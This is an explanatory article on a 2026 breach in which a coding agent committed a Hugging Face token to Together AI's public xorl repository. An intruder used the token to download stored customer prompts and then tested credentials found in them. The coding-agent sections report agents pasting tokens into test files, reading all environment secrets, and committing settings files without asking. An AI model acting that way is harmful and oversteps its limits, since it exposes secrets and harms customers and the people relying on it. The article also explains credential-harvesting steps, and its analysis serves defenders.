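# The Together AI prompt leak of June and July 2026

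## What Together AI does and what happened

The Together AI prompt leak was a data breach at Together AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. An outsider downloaded copies of prompts, the text and files that customers send to a model. The company had collected the copies from customer requests in June and July 2026 for software testing, and kept them in a private online store. An AI coding agent working on the company's software put a credential for that store, a secret string that works much like a password, into public code. The outsider found the credential and used it to access the store. Together AI announced the leak on 21 November 2026 in a notice titled *Security event*, 130 to 150 days after customers had sent most of the copied prompts.

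Nearly all of this comes from the company's own statements. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's notice in detail, and TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* gives the same route and the same three AI models. Both reports draw on that notice, so their agreement confirms what the company wrote but adds no evidence about what happened. The security firm Dragos, which had planted five of the secrets that the intruder later tried to use, is the outside party most likely to have its own records. It has not named the companies where it found stolen prompts.

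### The company

Together AI's legal name is Together Computer Inc. According to PromptArmor, a firm that sells reviews of AI vendors, Together AI was founded in June 2022, and its founders include Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Vipul Ved Prakash, who is now chief executive. Its main business is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It works mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. A large open-weight model needs several expensive processors working together, and a business that sends it a few thousand requests a day would leave them idle most of the time. An inference provider buys or rents the machines and spreads their cost over many customers.

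The leak concerns one product, serverless inference, which runs AI models on servers that many customers share and never see or manage. Each customer pays for use, so a shop whose support chatbot handles forty questions in the afternoon and none overnight pays for forty answers. In its notice, Together AI describes the stolen material as a subset of the prompts sent to this service. The company also rents out clusters of processors, sells dedicated machines to customers who do not want to share, and adapts models to a customer's own data.

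Together AI's head of security said in a conference talk, *Guardrails Gone Wild* (Chamorro, 2025), that the service received millions of prompts a day from more than 450,000 developers and enterprises. Faisal does not say how many prompts were taken or how many customers sent them, so we can infer little about the size of the leak from the size of the service.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at an insurance firm uses a coding assistant that runs on Kimi K2.6, one of the three models in the case, and asks why a payment script keeps failing. The question may be only a dozen words long, but the prompt is everything the assistant sends to the model in that request, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the script and the error messages from the last run. If the script contains a database password, the assistant sends that too. Models of this kind generally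 keep no memory between requests, so the assistant resends the earlier conversation with each new question, and a copy of one request from late in the session can contain most of an afternoon's work.

The assistant attaches the firm's own key, which the provider uses to identify whom to bill, and sends the request over an encrypted connection. At this point, only the programmer, the assistant and anyone at the firm with access to its logs can read the request.

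From there the request can go straight to Together AI or pass through a router such as OpenRouter, a service that takes requests in one format and sends each to one of many inference providers. Customers use a router to compare prices, or to switch providers when one fails, without rewriting their software. Encryption protects the prompt only between stops. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection, so the router's operator can read the whole prompt, whether or not anyone there does. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) cites Dragos for the general rule that the complete prompt and response are visible at every stop.

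A customer may not know how many companies a request passes through. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes a router that forwarded some traffic to a marketplace of resellers without disclosing it. Novita, another inference provider, confirmed in November that it had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops them. Anyone who chose Novita to keep prompts away from MiniMax would have been wrong about where those requests went.

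At the inference provider, a gateway typically receives the request, checks the key, records the usage and picks a machine. Staff who run the gateway can read what passes through it and can set it to keep copies. The last stop is the inference server, where software loads the model, feeds it the prompt and generates the answer. The prompt ordinarily has to be readable here for the model to process it, so an intruder on the server can read it too. NEAR AI, another provider, told its users in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that someone had broken into one of its inference servers through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode. The answer travels back through the same stops and can be read at each of them.

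Together AI says it lost the prompts from a separate store, not at any of these stops. The company had copied some requests into that store, which no customer's request passes through. A customer could have checked every stop on the path, found them all secure, and still had prompts in the store.

### Terms used in the case

Together AI kept the prompt samples in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. A repository stores code or data along with the history of changes, and the owner of a private one decides who may open it. The coding agent was working in a public repository called *xorl* on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone can read and copy a public repository.

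A credential is a secret string, such as a key, token or password, that grants access to a system. In the example above, the insurance firm's key and the database password in its script are both credentials. A service usually grants access to anyone who presents the string, so a stranger with a copy can do whatever the credential allows its owner to do. The credential in *xorl* gave access to the private repository on Hugging Face.

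It got there in a commit, which is a recorded change to a repository. If a developer commits a file containing a password, then deletes the password and commits again, the current file is clean, but the earlier version stays in the history for anyone who looks. For this reason, The Hacker News (2026) told users of Grok Build, a coding tool that had uploaded their repositories to its maker, in July to replace every exposed secret, including any they had committed and later deleted.

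A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and commits code with little human input. For example, when asked to fix a failing test, it reads the files, edits them and reruns the test until it passes, then commits the result. According to Together AI, a coding agent made the commit that contained the credential.

The intruder then searched the stolen prompts for more credentials and tried them, using some canaries in the process. A canary is a decoy credential or web address placed in one known spot, so that any use of it shows that someone has read that spot. Dragos, for instance, put working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts into test prompts, with a different set in each. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in with these keys, so when someone did, Dragos could tell which prompt that person or their software had read.

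Zero data retention (ZDR) is a setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts and responses after it has answered. A hospital might turn it on when requesting a summary of a patient's letter, so that the provider keeps neither the letter nor the summary. The provider's machines still have to hold the letter while they process it. OpenRouter customers can mark a single request so that it goes only to providers that offer ZDR.

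### Two other kinds of prompt leakage

Together AI called the incident "prompt leakage". Security specialists more often use that phrase for a chatbot revealing its system prompt in its answers. The system prompt is the operator's hidden instructions for how the bot should behave, and most chatbots have one. A user can sometimes talk the bot into reciting it, and might learn, for example, the largest discount a shop's assistant may offer. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, notes that Amazon's security team was still describing this as a persistent problem in July 2026. Chamorro's talk lists "system-prompt leakage" among the things that can happen when an attacker slips instructions into a model's input.

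The intruder used a valid credential to download files from a store, and did not need to get anything out of a model. The phrase could also suggest that one customer's data turned up in another customer's answers, but Faisal's account of the notice includes no such leak. The worry is reasonable because a serverless system handles many customers' requests on shared machines, and a fault in how it sorts them could send text to the wrong place. A model that a provider had trained on customers' prompts might also repeat pieces of them.

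### Dates

The public record has firm dates for when customers sent the prompts and for what companies published in November, but no firm date for the theft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2026 | First of four days on which customers made most of the sampled requests |
| 4, 8 and 14 July 2026 | The other three days |
| No date given | A coding agent commits the credential to the public repository |
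| No date given | The intruder downloads the prompt samples |
| No date given | Together AI reverses the commit |
| No date given | Together AI discovers the download |
| 19 November 2026 | Dragos publishes its study of stolen prompts |
| 21 November 2026 | Together AI publishes its notice |
| 22 November 2026 | OpenRouter announces action against several providers and links to Together AI's notice |

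The Dragos study is *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), written by the firm's chief research officer. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenRouter acted because of the study. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. It also lists security announcements from Novita, Phala and Together AI. OpenRouter presents these only as the announcements it has received, so they don't necessarily come from the three dropped providers. As of 1 December, it had not said which three it dropped.

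The four undated events can be put in a rough order. According to Faisal, the intruder obtained the credential while the commit was live, so the commit came before the download. The download must have happened before 21 November. If it included prompts from 14 July, as the notice implies, it happened on or after that day, which leaves a window of more than four months.

Together AI discovered the download at some point in the same period, separately from reversing the commit. The company says its automated scanning caught the exposed credential. Such a scanner finds secrets in code but cannot detect whether an outsider has already used them. The published dates are consistent with the company learning of the download within hours of reversing the commit or only months later.

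## How customer prompts came to be stored

The prompt samples in Together AI's Hugging Face repository came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. According to Faisal, customers made these requests mostly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026.

The four dates are ten, four and six days apart, which looks more like someone running a collection job on several occasions than a system copying a little traffic every day. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* gives 16 June as the release date of GLM-5.2, one of the models involved, eight days before the first of the four dates. Testing in the first weeks of serving a new model might explain the June collection, but Faisal's account of the notice gives no reason for the choice of days or models.

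### Why providers copy real requests

One reason to store prompts is to check the quality of answers. An inference provider changes its serving software often, and a faulty change can make answers worse without producing an error message. Suppose an update garbles one in fifty of a coding agent's commands. Engineers could find the fault by replaying a few thousand real requests through the old and new versions and comparing the answers. They might miss it if they used prompts they wrote themselves, which tend to be shorter and tidier than customers' prompts.

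Speed also depends on what customers send. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A question to a chatbot may be 20 tokens long, and a coding agent's prompt may be 100,000. A server tuned for the first may handle the second badly. To measure this effect, engineers need the length and timing of requests and some record of how much text the requests have in common. They can mostly collect this data without keeping the text itself.

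The words matter more for tuning a draft model, a small model that helps a large one write faster. A large model normally produces one token in each pass through its parameters. In speculative decoding, the draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. This check preserves the quality of the answer, so a bad draft model only makes it slower. Together AI's *Foundational research powering efficient inference at scale* gives the gain as 1.5 to 3 times the normal speed for predictable work such as completing code.

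The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the draft model's guesses. If the draft model proposes four tokens, and each has a probability *a* of being accepted once the previous ones have been, a single pass of the large model yields on average 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴ tokens. This is about 1.1 tokens when *a* is 10% and about 3.4 when it is 80%. The real speedup is smaller because the draft model takes time too. A draft model guesses better when it has been trained on text similar to what it will process, which for an inference provider is customers' requests and the answers to them.

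Together AI has built systems that do this. *ATLAS* describes a system with two draft models, one fixed and a smaller one that keeps learning from live traffic, and a controller that chooses between them. The system ran DeepSeek-V3.1 up to 3.18 times faster than ordinary decoding. When the large model was training on answers it generated, the share of drafted tokens it accepted rose from 10% to 80%. The company has since announced *Polymorphic Inference*, a product that adapts to changes in models, traffic and chips.

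Together AI had a commercial reason to learn from customers' prompts, but that doesn't show that it collected these samples for a draft model. A system can learn from live traffic as requests pass through, without anyone keeping the text for weeks. The only purpose Faisal mentions is testing, which most naturally means replaying requests to check the answers. Training a draft model is a less natural reading of the word, and would also raise a harder question about consent.

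### What "authorized" could mean

Together AI says it collected the samples "with authorization for testing purposes", in Faisal's wording, which leaves open who gave the authorization. Customers may have given it by accepting the company's terms and leaving a setting switched on, or someone inside the company may have approved the collection.

Together AI's terms of service, dated 19 May 2026, and its privacy policy, dated 17 December 2025, applied in mid-2026. The company has since edited the terms without updating their date, so the date does not quite prove what they contained in June. *Together AI Terms of Service*, a record kept by the legal-document tracker ConductAtlas, flags two important changes, the latest in October. One concerns payments and the other a link to a model's license, so the clauses on customers' content were probably the same in the summer. ConductAtlas also captured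 the privacy policy on 11 July, between two of the sampling days.

The best evidence that customers consented is in the company's documentation. Together AI told customers in *Privacy and security*, an undated page that was online before the notice, that it stored prompts and responses by default and might use them for "product improvements". An organization's administrator could turn storage off, which switched on zero data retention. In its privacy policy, Together AI also reserved the right to use personal data, which includes prompts, to "provide, maintain, and improve" its services. Testing new software on stored prompts fits both descriptions. On this reading, any customer who had left storage on had authorized the collection.

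The terms of service are more restrictive. Customers own their content, and they license Together AI to copy and use it "solely as necessary to provide the Services". The company could argue that a reliable service has to be tested on real requests. A customer could reply that copying customers' prompts wasn't necessary, because the company could have written its own test prompts or asked for volunteers. Another clause allows the company to improve its services with "Usage Data", such as logs and performance figures, but that category excludes customers' content. However, the clause on zero data retention promises that the company won't use a customer's content to improve its services once the setting is on. That promise would be nearly pointless if the company never used content this way when the setting was off.

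These documents gave Together AI a reasonable basis for testing software on prompts from customers who had left storage on. But this consent was weak, because it relied on a default that many customers may never have noticed. Together AI applies the storage setting of the organization whose key is sent with the request, and a router such as OpenRouter normally sends requests under its own key. A programmer who used Kimi K2.6 this way could not have turned off storage at Together AI, whatever privacy options the router offered.

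If Together AI did train a draft model on the samples, the default would be a much weaker defense. The company promises in its privacy policy not to train its models on customers' data without their explicit consent, and ConductAtlas' *Opt-In Consent Required for Model Training* confirms that the policy contained this clause on 11 July. The documentation says the matching setting, which is off by default, covers models "released by Together AI and partners". A draft model that never leaves the company's servers arguably falls under the policy's broad promise but outside the documentation's narrower description.

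"Authorization for testing purposes" could at least as naturally mean internal approval. Customers had a setting for product improvements, but these documents contain no request for them to approve testing as such. Companies often require a manager or a security team to sign off before engineers copy production data into a test. Such an approval would mean that the engineers had followed the rules, but not that any customer had agreed. Faisal's account is compatible with either reading or both.

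Some providers promise not to use customers' content to develop or improve their services, without requiring customers to change a setting. OpenAI does so in its *Business terms*. Together AI's standard terms create no duty of confidentiality unless the two sides agree to one in writing. Together AI does promise to run a security program, in line with industry standards, designed to prevent unauthorized access to customers' content.

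### What one request can hold

A coding agent resends its session each time it calls the model, according to Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads*. It does this much more often than its user types anything. When the model requests a folder's contents, software on the programmer's machine lists the files, and the agent adds the list to what it sends next. It also adds the contents of each file it opens and the output of each command.

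Passwords end up in prompts the same way, when an agent opens a configuration file or runs a command that prints the machine's settings, including any keys stored there. The programmer may not know that the agent has read a secret. The secret is then sent again with every later request in the session, unless the agent's software removes it.

Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy inference server that automated scanners found and that ended up in directories of "free" AI models under the names of models people wanted. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent the conversation so far, a file listing, the paths of its working folders, and a full list of the functions it could run on the developer's machine. Security Arsenal does not mention a password in that request, but it warns that operators of such servers can see any secrets an agent has picked up. The Together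 AI samples are better evidence that requests can contain secrets, since the intruder found credentials in them to test. At least five of those credentials were decoys, and as of 22 November Together AI had not established whether any were real.

Together AI's terms prohibit customers from sending financial or medical information, or sensitive personal data such as passport numbers. The rule doesn't mention passwords or keys. It is easy to follow when a person writes the prompt, but an agent that opens files on its own can break it, for instance by reading a spreadsheet of test data exported from the real customer database.

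### How a small sample reaches many sessions

Because agents resend so much, a provider that copies a tiny share of requests can end up with parts of many sessions. If it copies a random share *r* of requests, the chance that it misses all *n* requests in a session is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance that it copies at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a provider that copies one request in a thousand and a session of 200 requests, that chance is about 18%. These figures are illustrative, as Faisal gives no sampling rate.

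On those assumptions, a million requests from 5,000 such sessions would yield about 1,000 copies, with something from roughly 900 different sessions. How much each copy contains depends on when in the session the agent sent it. If sessions grow at a steady pace, a randomly chosen request holds half of its session on average, and one in four holds at least three quarters. A copy of the last request holds nearly everything. (Some coding assistants replace the older parts of a long session with a summary, in which case a late copy holds less.)

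The effect on a password is larger. A password that appears in only one request has a 0.1% chance of ending up in the sample. If the agent reads it after the 20th request and then resends it in the remaining 180 requests, the chance rises to about 16%.

All this assumes that the provider picks requests independently. An engineer might instead record everything that reaches one machine for an hour. That would capture fewer sessions but many consecutive requests from each, especially as providers have a reason to keep a session on one machine. The machine can reuse its processed version of the earlier text, known as a prefix cache, instead of processing that text again at each turn. The four collection dates would fit either method.

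Faisal's account also leaves out how many prompts the samples contained, how many customers had sent them, and whether the company had stored the models' answers with them. The number of prompts can't be estimated from the five decoys without knowing how many of Dragos's test prompts went to these three models on the sampled days and how many decoys the intruder never tried.

It is also unclear whether Together AI redacted the samples before storing them, for example by blanking out names and passwords. If it did, the process missed at least the five decoy credentials. The company was still reviewing the prompts for sensitive personal information when it published its notice, so it evidently could not assume it had already removed all of it.

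### Copies outside the serving system

When an engineer copies a prompt from the serving system to a separate store, the protections on the original do not automatically apply to the copy. Deletion is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default. A timer like this clears only the logs, so any entries an engineer has copied into a repository will still be there on day 31 unless someone has set a second timer. Even after someone deletes the copies, they may remain in the repository's history.

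Together AI's privacy policy sets no fixed period for keeping prompts. The company promises to keep personal data only as long as it needs to, and directs customers who want to delete their prompts to an option in their settings. It is unclear whether that option affected the copies at Hugging Face. To delete a customer's prompts there, the company would have needed a record of which customer had sent each sample. Removing customers' names from the samples would have given them some protection, but also made their prompts harder to find and delete. If the intruder took everything in a single download, the copies from 24 June may have been 20 days old or more by then.

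Together AI had told customers in its documentation that it did not share stored prompts with third parties, and Hugging Face is a separate company. The privacy policy allows sharing with vendors that provide services on Together AI's behalf, which would normally include a company that rents out storage, so the two statements can be reconciled. But a customer who had read only the documentation would not have expected to find prompts on another company's site.

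A break-in at a company that stores data for others can expose that data. Hugging Face published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, two days after the last main sampling day. Faisal's account of the Together AI notice attributes the download to Together AI's own exposed credential and does not mention the Hugging Face intrusion.

The records of who has read a prompt are also split up. A download from a Hugging Face repository goes through Hugging Face's servers, so it doesn't appear in the logs of Together AI's gateway or set off an alarm that monitors the gateway for unusual traffic. A provider can restrict its serving system to certain staff on certain networks, but those restrictions don't apply to a repository elsewhere unless someone sets them up again.

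## How a coding agent exposed the credential

The credential for the prompt store became public through *xorl*, the GitHub repository where one of Together AI's coding agents was working. According to Faisal, the intruder already had a copy by the time automated scanning caught the exposure and the company reversed the commit.

Faisal doesn't name the agent or the file, or report what instructions the agent had, whether a person looked at its work or how long the commit was live. He writes that the agent "committed" the credential, while TrustList writes that it "pushed" it. A commit stays on the machine where the agent is working until it is pushed (uploaded) to GitHub. If a person pushed the commit, they had a chance to look at it first. But TrustList's wording may just be a paraphrase of the company's notice.

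### What xorl is

xorl is software for training large language models. Together AI describes it in its documentation as a framework that spreads training over many processors. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one processor, so engineers divide it, for instance by giving each processor some of the layers or a slice of every layer. xorl lets them combine several of these methods. It also supports reinforcement learning, in which a model answers prompts, a program scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model toward the ones that scored well. In the setup that Together AI's *RL Training* describes, a modified version of SGLang produces the answers.

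A developer working on xorl has an ordinary reason to keep a Hugging Face credential on their machine. According to Together AI's *Local Training Config*, the settings file for a training run accepts the address of a model on Hugging Face. Downloading a private model requires a credential.

It is less obvious why that credential would also open a store of customers' prompts. Hugging Face users can limit an access token, the site's usual credential, to named repositories, or create one that opens everything they can read. An engineer who wanted the agent to download models might have given it a broad token that also opened the prompt store. Together AI has since moved toward "scoped" credentials, which work only for particular purposes, and that fits this explanation.

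The other possibility is that the agent was meant to have the prompts. Reinforcement learning needs prompts, and real customer requests would be convenient for trying out a training loop. In that case, the "testing" for which Together AI collected the samples included tests of training software as well as of the software that serves customers. The choice of repository is the only detail in Faisal's account that supports this, and a broad token would explain it just as well.

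### From a working file to a public commit

A coding agent might run a test that loads data from a private Hugging Face repository and be refused access. The token it needs is already on the machine in an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read while they run. A careful programmer would have the test look up the variable, so that the code contains only its name. An agent can also print the variable and paste the token into the test. The test passes either way, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. AI Productivity describes agents pasting tokens into test files and configuration templates.

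Agents sometimes read far more secrets than a task requires. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which an assistant could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's variables instead, and exposed live passwords.

Git, the program that records changes, commits only the files that a developer or agent selects. One command selects every new or changed file in the folder, except those on the project's ignore list. Developers usually put files meant to hold secrets on that list, but they wouldn't know to add a test script that an agent wrote two minutes earlier and that nobody expected to contain a token.

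Several checks can catch the token after that, but some run too late. A developer can install a program that scans each commit on their own machine and blocks the commit if it finds a secret. GitHub's push protection refuses an upload that contains a credential GitHub recognizes. Both work before anyone outside can read the code.

Many teams rely instead on reviewing pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version of the code. This works well in a private repository, but in a public one the proposed changes are public as soon as the developer pushes them, so any token they contain is already exposed by the time a reviewer notices it. Together AI has since begun checking all pull requests for credentials, which suggests that it had not checked every one before. The new check will keep a token out of the main version, but it won't prevent the token from becoming public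 unless the check runs before the developer pushes the changes.

Standard Hugging Face tokens are easy to recognize because they start with "hf_". The company's scanner ran too late, but it probably had little trouble identifying the credential if it was one of these tokens.

### Reverting and revoking

Git reverts a commit by adding a new one that undoes it, so the old commit stays in the history. A public commit that removes a token can even lead people to the earlier one that contains it. The owner can also rewrite the history to remove the old commit from the repository, but this doesn't change existing copies. Together AI tells new users of xorl to install it by cloning the repository, which normally copies its history too. Other people may also have made forks, which are copies under their own GitHub accounts. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code被爆把密码写进项目文件，GitHub上发现2539个真实凭据*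 (2026) warns that a secret can remain in a fork after the original owner has deleted it. An intruder who has already saved the token doesn't need any of these copies.

Revoking a credential makes every copy useless at once because the service stops accepting it. For this reason, toolpotion (2026) advises developers in *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo？* to replace an exposed credential before cleaning up the commit history.

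Faisal reports that Together AI reversed the commit but does not mention whether it revoked the credential, so no revocation date is public. The company very likely did revoke it, since leaving it active after finding it in public code would have been extraordinary. By Faisal's account, however, the intruder took the samples before the company reversed the commit. If so, revoking the credential when it reversed the commit could have prevented a second download but not the first.

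Owners often leave exposed credentials active for a long time. In January 2026, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 still-working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face.

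Even a direct warning may not get an exposed key disabled promptly. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a key to the company's models on GitHub. BeyondMachines' *xAI employee leaked private API key on GitHub exposing internal LLMs* reports that GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key kept working for another 59 days, until GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April.

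Attackers can be much faster than this. Toolpotion mentions a case, described by the security research team Unit 42, in which a leaked key was on sale within minutes. A single case doesn't tell us how long attackers usually take, and GitGuardian's figures measure only how slowly owners respond. But minutes are plausible, because GitHub publishes a feed of activity in public repositories and anyone can write a program that searches it for strings that look like keys. The intruder may therefore have had no particular interest in Together AI.

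A scheduled scan offers little protection against attackers this fast. A daily scan finds a new secret after 12 hours on average, and an attacker's program that needs five minutes to get the key would have it for nearly all of that time. There are no reports that Together AI has disclosed how often it runs its own scans.

### Secrets in Claude Code's settings files

The best recent evidence on how coding agents leak credentials is a study of a settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps in each project's folder. The security company Apiiro published the study on 5 November 2026, about two weeks before Together AI's notice.

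Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If a developer wants to look something up in a database, the agent may propose a command that contains the database password. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent saves a rule that lets it run the command without asking. Toolpotion explains that the rule can be a general pattern, such as any command that starts with "npm test", or the exact command that the developer approved. If the agent saves the exact command, the rule includes the password in plain text.

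Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in 103,617 public repositories on GitHub, and 1,122 of the copies, about 1.1%, contained at least one secret. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*, gives the number of different secrets in them as 1,379, of which 501 could open a database without any further step. Apiiro then looked at the repositories' histories, at a second settings file that teams share, and at saved conversations with agents. This brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, as Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports. (Some coverage, including InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), gives 1,122 as a number of secrets, but it is the number of files.)

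Apiiro did not test the credentials, so some may have already stopped working, as IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) points out. In an earlier, smaller study, the AI security company Lakera searched about 46,500 published software packages and found the same settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. That is seven times Apiiro's rate, although packages and repositories are too different for the two figures to be really comparable.

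The file becomes riskier with use, because each time the user selects "don't ask again," Claude Code can add another command to it. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with recent models, including Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. The fault is therefore in how the software around the model stores permissions, and a more capable model would not fix it.

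The settings file isn't supposed to leave the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds it to a list of files that Git should ignore on that computer. The list doesn't travel with the project, so it doesn't protect the file if the developer copies the folder to another machine. It also has no effect if someone has already committed the file. IT之家 adds that Claude Code sometimes committed changes to the file itself, without asking the user. This part of the study most resembles what Together AI describes.

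UpGuard, a security company, had missed the problem when it collected 18,470 of these files from public repositories to study which commands developers let the agent run without asking permission. It described such files as not containing credentials.

Common scanners missed many of the secrets. Apiiro ran two free ones, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files in which it had found secrets. According to toolpotion, Gitleaks flagged 564 files (50%), TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and 215 were missed by both. Together, the scanners flagged 907 files (81%), but only 300 were flagged by both. These rates may be too high because they leave out any secrets that Apiiro also missed.

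Most of the files that both scanners missed contained passwords typed into a command. Passwords have no fixed pattern, so a scanner has to recognize them from the surrounding words. Toolpotion suggests adding a rule that looks for the parts of a command that usually come right before a password. Together AI's weakness was different, because its scanner did detect the credential.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. According to IT之家, he wrote that the settings file should never have gone into version control, that users should run a secret scanner, and that the team was considering building one into Claude Code. Users had reported related problems in August 2025, but those reports were closed after 60 days without activity.

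None of this establishes that Together AI's agent was Claude Code or that the credential was in a settings file. An approved command containing a Hugging Face token would produce the same kind of leak, but so would the test script described earlier.

### Whether the agent was the cause

People were publishing credentials by mistake long before they had coding agents. Krebs on Security (2025) described the exposure of the xAI key as a developer's error. Two and a half months later, on 13 July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency committed a script containing another xAI key. That key gave access to more than four dozen models, according to BeyondMachines' *DOGE employee exposes AI API keys in source code*. GitGuardian counted 11 million leaked secrets in public GitHub commits in 2021, when few developers had an AI tool that could make a commit. It counted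 about 28.65 million in 2025, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. If the agent caused the whole difference, it would be responsible for 17 extra leaks in every 1,000 commits, or just over half of the leaks in commits made with it.

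There are good reasons to doubt that Claude Code caused the whole difference, because the comparison doesn't hold the developer or the project constant. GitGuardian notes that more people who aren't developers are building apps with AI, and beginners may leak more secrets whatever tools they use. People who use a coding agent may also be more likely to build software that calls AI services, which needs keys. Only commits that name Claude Code count as its work, so the overall figure includes an unknown number of commits from other agents or from Claude Code without the label. If those agents leak secrets at a similar rate, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one.

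It is also possible that the percentages count secrets, not commits that contain one. GitHub had 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, and 28.65 million secrets across them is about 1.5 per 100. In that case, one commit with twenty keys would count as much as twenty commits with one key each. If agents make larger commits than people do, they would have a higher rate per commit even if they were just as careful with each line. AI CERTS's *Secret Sprawl 2026* (2026) adds that the gap narrowed late in the year, which would be odd if carelessness were a fixed trait of coding agents. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, headed its announcement with the remark that the "human factor" was still critical.

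A fairer test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without an agent. Until someone runs one, the figures show only that commits made with Claude Code leaked more often in 2025, and that the agent may be part of the reason. They are even weaker evidence about Together AI, whose engineers build training software and are not typical GitHub users.

An agent has more opportunities than a person to make this mistake because it can read files, print settings and commit code many times in an hour, and nobody may look at each step. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents posting internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organizations, a scale of accidental uploading that requires automation.

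The agent's commit led to a leak only because of several earlier decisions by people at Together AI. Someone at the company put customers' prompts in a store that a single credential could open from outside its network. The agent could read that credential, and it could commit to a public repository without passing a scan that could block the commit. An engineer who pasted the same token into the same file would have exposed the same prompts. A credential that expired after an hour might have protected the prompts in either case.

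How to divide the blame depends on what the agent was told. If it was told never to commit secrets and did so anyway, that would be a reason to distrust instructions as a safeguard. If it had no such rule, or if an engineer gave it the token and asked it to make a test pass, the mistake was mostly human. There are no reports that Together AI has released those instructions or named the agent.

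## What the intruder did with the prompts

The intruder downloaded the prompt samples, searched them for credentials to other services, and tested the ones they found. Faisal takes this sequence from Together AI's notice. Five of the tested credentials were Dragos's canaries, and on 22 November the company was still reviewing whether the intruder had found any real ones.

Together AI probably has better evidence for some of these steps than for others. Hugging Face may have logged the download. The search presumably took place on a machine the intruder controlled, so Together AI most likely inferred it from the credential tests that followed. Each test leaves a trace at the service that issued the credential. Dragos sees when someone tries a canary, but only the customer or its hosting company can see an attempt to use a customer's database password.

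The five canaries are therefore the minimum number of credentials the intruder tried. The intruder could have tried hundreds of others without Together AI having any record of it. If the company still has the samples, it can scan them for real credentials, but each credential's owner has to check its own logs to see whether anyone has used it.

A basic test is quick and does no damage. For example, a program can look up which account an Amazon cloud key belongs to, and the lookup succeeds only if the key works. Dragos's Amazon keys would have passed this test, and the intruder would have had to look inside the accounts to see that they were empty. Dragos also planted passwords and web addresses, and Faisal doesn't report which kinds the intruder tried.

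### Why thieves want stored prompts

Suppose the samples included the insurance firm's payment script, with the database password in it. A thief could learn from the script how one program works. If the database accepts connections from the internet, the thief could also use the password to read every policyholder's records, even though none of the policyholders appeared in any prompt. The harm depends on what the credential gives access to, so a leak of a few hundred prompts can do more damage than one of a million.

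Coding agents pick up secrets as they work, so a provider that stores prompts from many companies' agents may hold keys to all of those companies' systems. An intruder can find the keys with little effort, because the free scanners that developers use on their own code work just as well on stolen text.

Dragos has recorded what thieves did with its Amazon keys after stealing prompts from three providers it hasn't named. According to KBY Technologies, the thieves tested some keys within hours, listed the files in the accounts and searched Amazon's password stores for more secrets. They also tried to create new users, which can keep working after the owner revokes the stolen key. The Together AI intruder may have done less, since Faisal mentions only tests.

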